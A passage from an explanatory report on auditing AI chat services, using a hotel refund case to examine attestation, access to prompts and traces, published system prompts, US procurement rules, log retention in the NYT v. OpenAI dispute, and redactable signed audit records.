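| Recomputation | Yes, within a tolerance | Often | Yes, if the checker has the text | No, unless the checker also reruns the router | Developer, and the operator for the prompt | The checker and its copy of the model |
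| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Depends on the system | Yes, if the proof covers it | No, unless the proof includes the router | Developer, and the operator for its part | The mathematics, the proof software and the published commitment |

Attestation is currently the only practical way to check a whole request, including the router, at a price a commercial service could afford. It requires the companies' agreement, but the hotel can run a statistical test without it, immediately and for a few cents.

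### Does attestation solve the problem?

If the operator and the developer had both used attestation on 3 November, the reply to the guest would have come with valid signatures showing that the approved router had compared a score of 0.83 with a threshold of 0.80, and that the small model had received version 3 of the short template. The guest would still have lost his €400. Attestation can prove which configuration ran, but somebody has to decide whether it was fit for questions about non-refundable bookings.

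The same applies to the software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A measurement is useful only if someone has reviewed the source code and can confirm that it produces the measured program. If the router reads its threshold from a settings file that nobody measured, the operator could lower the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 without changing the measurement.

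Partial attestation can be useful if customers understand its limits. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that puts a public safety filter around a private agent and signs a hash of each question and response. A user can verify, without seeing the agent, that the filter ran. But the hotel's filter for offensive content ran correctly and still let the false promise through.

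Attestation also can't show that every request went through the protected system. If the operator sent 9,000 of the hotel's 10,000 daily questions to the attested router and the rest to an ordinary server, the 9,000 signatures would all be valid. The hotel can prevent this by refusing to display any reply without a valid signature. But it would be tempted to relax that rule whenever the attested router was down, which is also when the operator is most likely to fall back on an ordinary server.

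There are more gaps when a request passes through several companies. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that link a request to its output across intermediaries and distinguish permitted rewriting from tampering. These records could help the hotel find where its template changed. But as Song observes of receipts in general, the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

A signature on every displayed reply doesn't show whether other replies were discarded. The operator could have its software ask the small model the same question five times and pass on only the answer the operator preferred, with a valid signature. It would help if the protected software numbered every reply the model produced. If the hotel received reply 4,117 and then reply 4,122, it could ask what had happened to the four in between.

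## Who should be able to see the prompts and the records?

Even if the platform operator had kept a complete, signed trace of the refund question, the hotel would still need the operator's permission to read it. A law or contract can require a company to keep a record without giving anyone else the right to see it.

### Who has to ask whom

Each of the three companies holds part of the evidence about the guest's reply.

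| Company | What it holds | What it would need to request |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Its templates and approvals, the booking record and the chat transcript | From the operator: the routing decision, the history of the threshold and the finished prompt. From the developer: the dated model version and any added instructions |
| Platform operator | The routing decision, the threshold change, its own style line and the finished prompt | From the hotel: the approval for each template and the meaning of "NR". From the developer: the same items that the hotel needs, and whether a fallback or safeguard affected the request |
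| Model developer | The model version, its own instructions and, if it kept it, the prompt as it arrived | From the operator: the request's identifier and the source of each part of the prompt. From the hotel: the correct refund policy |

Requests for information usually follow the chain of contracts. The guest deals with the hotel, the hotel with the operator, and the operator with the developer, so the guest's question about the developer's hidden instructions would have to pass through two companies before reaching one that could answer it. Either of the two might prefer not to pursue it. By following the operator's trace, for instance, the hotel would find the threshold that the operator lowered in October to cut costs.

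The hotel should therefore settle access before there is a dispute. Its contract could require the operator to provide the trace of any request within ten days of being asked, keep traces for two years, and get matching promises from the developer. The guest has no such contract, but in the EU he can ask the hotel for a copy of his personal data. That would include his question and booking record but probably not the short template, because it contains nothing about him.

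### What Anthropic and xAI publish

If companies published their system prompts, nobody would have to ask for them. Anthropic began publishing its chat products' prompts in August 2024. In *Anthropic Release Notes*, Willison (2024) welcomed them as a kind of documentation that AI companies don't otherwise provide.

The collection is incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search turned on, use versions it doesn't publish. Updates to these prompts also don't apply to the API, so the prompts reveal little about a product that a business builds with Claude. The page's earlier wording didn't mention unpublished versions, so the newer note is an improvement.

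xAI has published prompts since the Grok incident of May 2025. xAI keeps them in a public repository that covers its chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. They are template files, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* explains, and software fills them in for each conversation. One template from 2025, which Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* reproduces in Chinese, has a line about web search that the software omits if search is off, and lines about memory that it adds only if memory is on. These two switches alone produce four different prompts, and the file doesn't show which one a particular user got.

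A published prompt may also be out of date. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI partly blamed a line telling it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line never appeared in the history of the published prompts, so anyone relying on them to audit Grok that week would have examined the wrong text. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended having software update it whenever a new prompt went live.

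Anthropic's published text left out the descriptions of some tools, but other companies published even less at the time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their frontier systems, and Meta and DeepSeek published none for the chat services they ran themselves.

### Should companies publish their prompts?

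Publishing prompts lets people who have no contract with a company find problems. If the hotel had published its templates, a consumer group could have noticed that version 3 of the short one lacked the reminder about refundable bookings. The guest would have gained less, because he would have seen two templates without knowing which one the router had picked for him. Chaturvedi and colleagues also warn against confusing transparency with accountability, since a company can publish a text and face no consequences for what is in it.

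Companies often treat prompts as trade secrets because a competitor could quickly copy a prompt that took months of testing to develop. That concern is reasonable, but collections of leaked prompts from dozens of vendors suggest that secrecy doesn't protect them very well.

The risk that people will exploit the instructions is a better reason for secrecy. Suppose the hotel tells its assistant to offer unhappy guests a 20 percent refund and to go up to 50 percent if they persist. If the hotel publishes that instruction, guests will know to ask for 50 percent. A detailed list of what a fraud filter looks for would likewise help fraudsters. But the hotel doesn't need to hide its rule against refunding non-refundable bookings, because it already prints that rule in its terms.

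The operator should probably publish the general rules and the dates they change, and show negotiating limits and filter details only to auditors. It could also return a hash of the published template with each reply, so that anyone could check whether the software had used the published text.

### What the US government asks its suppliers

The US government is a large enough customer to demand information that a hotel might not get. In December 2025, the director of its Office of Management and Budget (OMB), Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies what to request when they buy language models. This memorandum, M-26-04, implements an executive order requiring models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It has two levels of disclosure:

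| Level | What the agency requests |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model it buys | An acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for users; and a way to report outputs that break the principles |
| Enhanced, if the agency decides it needs more | Information such as system prompts, content filters, bias tests, and changes by a seller that didn't develop the model |

System prompts appear only on the enhanced list, and an agency may choose not to request them. At that level, a reseller or platform operator may have to disclose its own system prompts, classifiers, fine-tuning and filters. Vought acknowledges that what such a seller knows about the underlying model depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. He also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practical.

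Suppose a federal agency bought the refund assistant for its campsites. At the minimum level, it would get the developer's general documents and an address for complaints. At the enhanced level, it could also ask for the operator's line about short, friendly answers. Neither level includes the router's threshold or a trace of an individual request, so the agency would need to add those to its contract.

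The memorandum is still in force and expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB decides otherwise. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memorandum doesn't bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them.

Agencies have implemented it differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers, contains a clause that applies to subcontractors at every tier. On request, a contractor must provide enough information to describe the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. The department also requires audit logs and advance written notice of certain material changes. However, a description can leave out the important part. For example, "Tells the model how to answer simple refund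 questions" accurately describes both version 2 and version 3 of the hotel's short template.

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued an AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording and instead requires reasonable efforts to make models answer factually. The government may run its own automated tests. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance, but the operator in the hotel's case may have thought its new threshold did none of these. The June draft had exempted trade secrets from documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

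The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for solicitations and contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. One template lets them select the transparency requirements, so a supplier's disclosures may vary between contracts.

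### How long should a company keep the text?

Anthropic required everyone who used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests of abstract reasoning. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over its private questions. The rule that preserved evidence for Anthropic therefore kept the public from getting an independent measurement of the model's reasoning.

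Thirty days may still be too short for a dispute. If the developer of the hotel's small model had the same rule, it would delete the guest's request of 3 November on 3 December. A complaint that reached the developer on 10 December would come too late.

Some developers offer business customers contracts that bar the developer from storing prompts or replies after processing them, with certain exceptions. An audit is still possible if the customer keeps its own copy. The customer could store the finished prompt while the developer kept only the request's identifier, the time, the dated model version and a hash of the prompt. If the customer later produced the prompt, an auditor could check it against the hash. The contract would have to allow the developer to keep these records.

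Keeping text also makes it available to more people. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that staff at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven, but an audit programme that gave reviewers unrestricted access to guests' chats would invite the same complaint.

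### The ChatGPT logs in court

A court order may also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing the company over copyright, had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would probably delete those chats. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that district judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's privacy objections and suggested that the company's user agreement already allowed retention for legal proceedings.

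OpenAI said the order didn't cover API customers with no-retention agreements. Its duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025, but the dispute over access to existing logs continued. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the sample down to 20 million, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*.

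A random sample of 20 million conversations is large enough to estimate how often something happens. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced a newspaper article, the sample would contain about 200 examples, and that number would typically vary by √200 ≈ 14, or 7 percent, due to chance. With 120 million conversations, the variation would be about 3 percent. But the hotel's guest needs one particular conversation, which neither sample would reliably include.

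OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider her order to produce the 20 million logs. She refused, finding the records relevant and the privacy safeguards adequate, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* explains that the safeguards included removing personal information, and that the publishers could search the logs but could copy or print only directly relevant material.

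In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The date matters because later logs might show how well the filter worked rather than what the model generated without it.

The publishers say the logs they received didn't give them usable evidence. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and redacted the sample until it was "unusable". If OpenAI did replace logs selectively, a larger sample wouldn't correct the bias. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* adds that, according to the filings, the redactions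 hid newspapers' names and reporters' bylines, details that would help the publishers find copies of their own articles.

Сизов also reports the publishers' unproven claim that OpenAI had about 78 million de-identified conversations before they sued, although the company had argued that preparing such data would be burdensome. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November.

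### Sealed records and redaction

Answering the hotel's guest doesn't require giving him access to millions of chats or publishing the operator's whole log. The operator's software could encrypt each trace with a separate key and divide that key among the operator, the hotel and an independent trustee, so that any two of them could open the trace. After a complaint, the hotel and the trustee could open the guest's trace without the operator's consent, and other guests' traces would stay sealed. The software should also record each time someone opens a trace.

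Ojewale and colleagues likewise want audit trails to have set permissions for internal reviewers and outside overseers. EU data protection law offers a precedent. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

An auditor who receives a redacted trace needs to know that nobody has changed the rest of it. The software can give each field its own random number r and compute

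hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ fieldᵢ)

It then hashes all the values together and signs the result:

root = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

To hide the guest's name, the operator removes the name and its random number but leaves the hash. The auditor can recompute the root from the visible fields and the remaining hashes. The operator can't substitute a different name if a judge later orders it to reveal the original. As with a secret prompt, the random numbers stop anyone from guessing a hidden value, such as one of a hotel's dozen rate codes.

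The operator could use the same method to delete personal details after six months while keeping the routing score, threshold and template version for years. An auditor could still show that the guest got version 3, but she couldn't replay his exact question.

Hashes don't show whether a redaction is fair. If the operator removed the whole booking record as personal data, "NR" would disappear with it, and the auditor wouldn't know that the small model had missed a clue. So someone independent has to be able to challenge the operator's redactions.

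| Audience | What it should receive | What it can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | A notice naming the model and any fallback, with a reference number | Which reply to complain about and whether a substitute model answered | Why the router chose that model, or what the template omitted |
| Public | General system prompts and dates of changes | The rules a company says it uses | Which version applied to a particular person |
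| Hotel | Traces of its own guests' requests | The template, model, score and threshold behind a reply | The developer's hidden instructions, unless the developer discloses them |
| Independent auditor | Sealed records and access for replay tests | Whether the template or the model made the error more likely | Events that nobody recorded |
| Court | Relevant records and testimony | What happened and why staff made their decisions | The contents of records that no longer exist |

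Small businesses would benefit most if operators supplied traces by default. A family guesthouse can't negotiate a special contract, or hire an auditor when only €400 is at stake, but it could read a template version and a routing score if they came with each reply.
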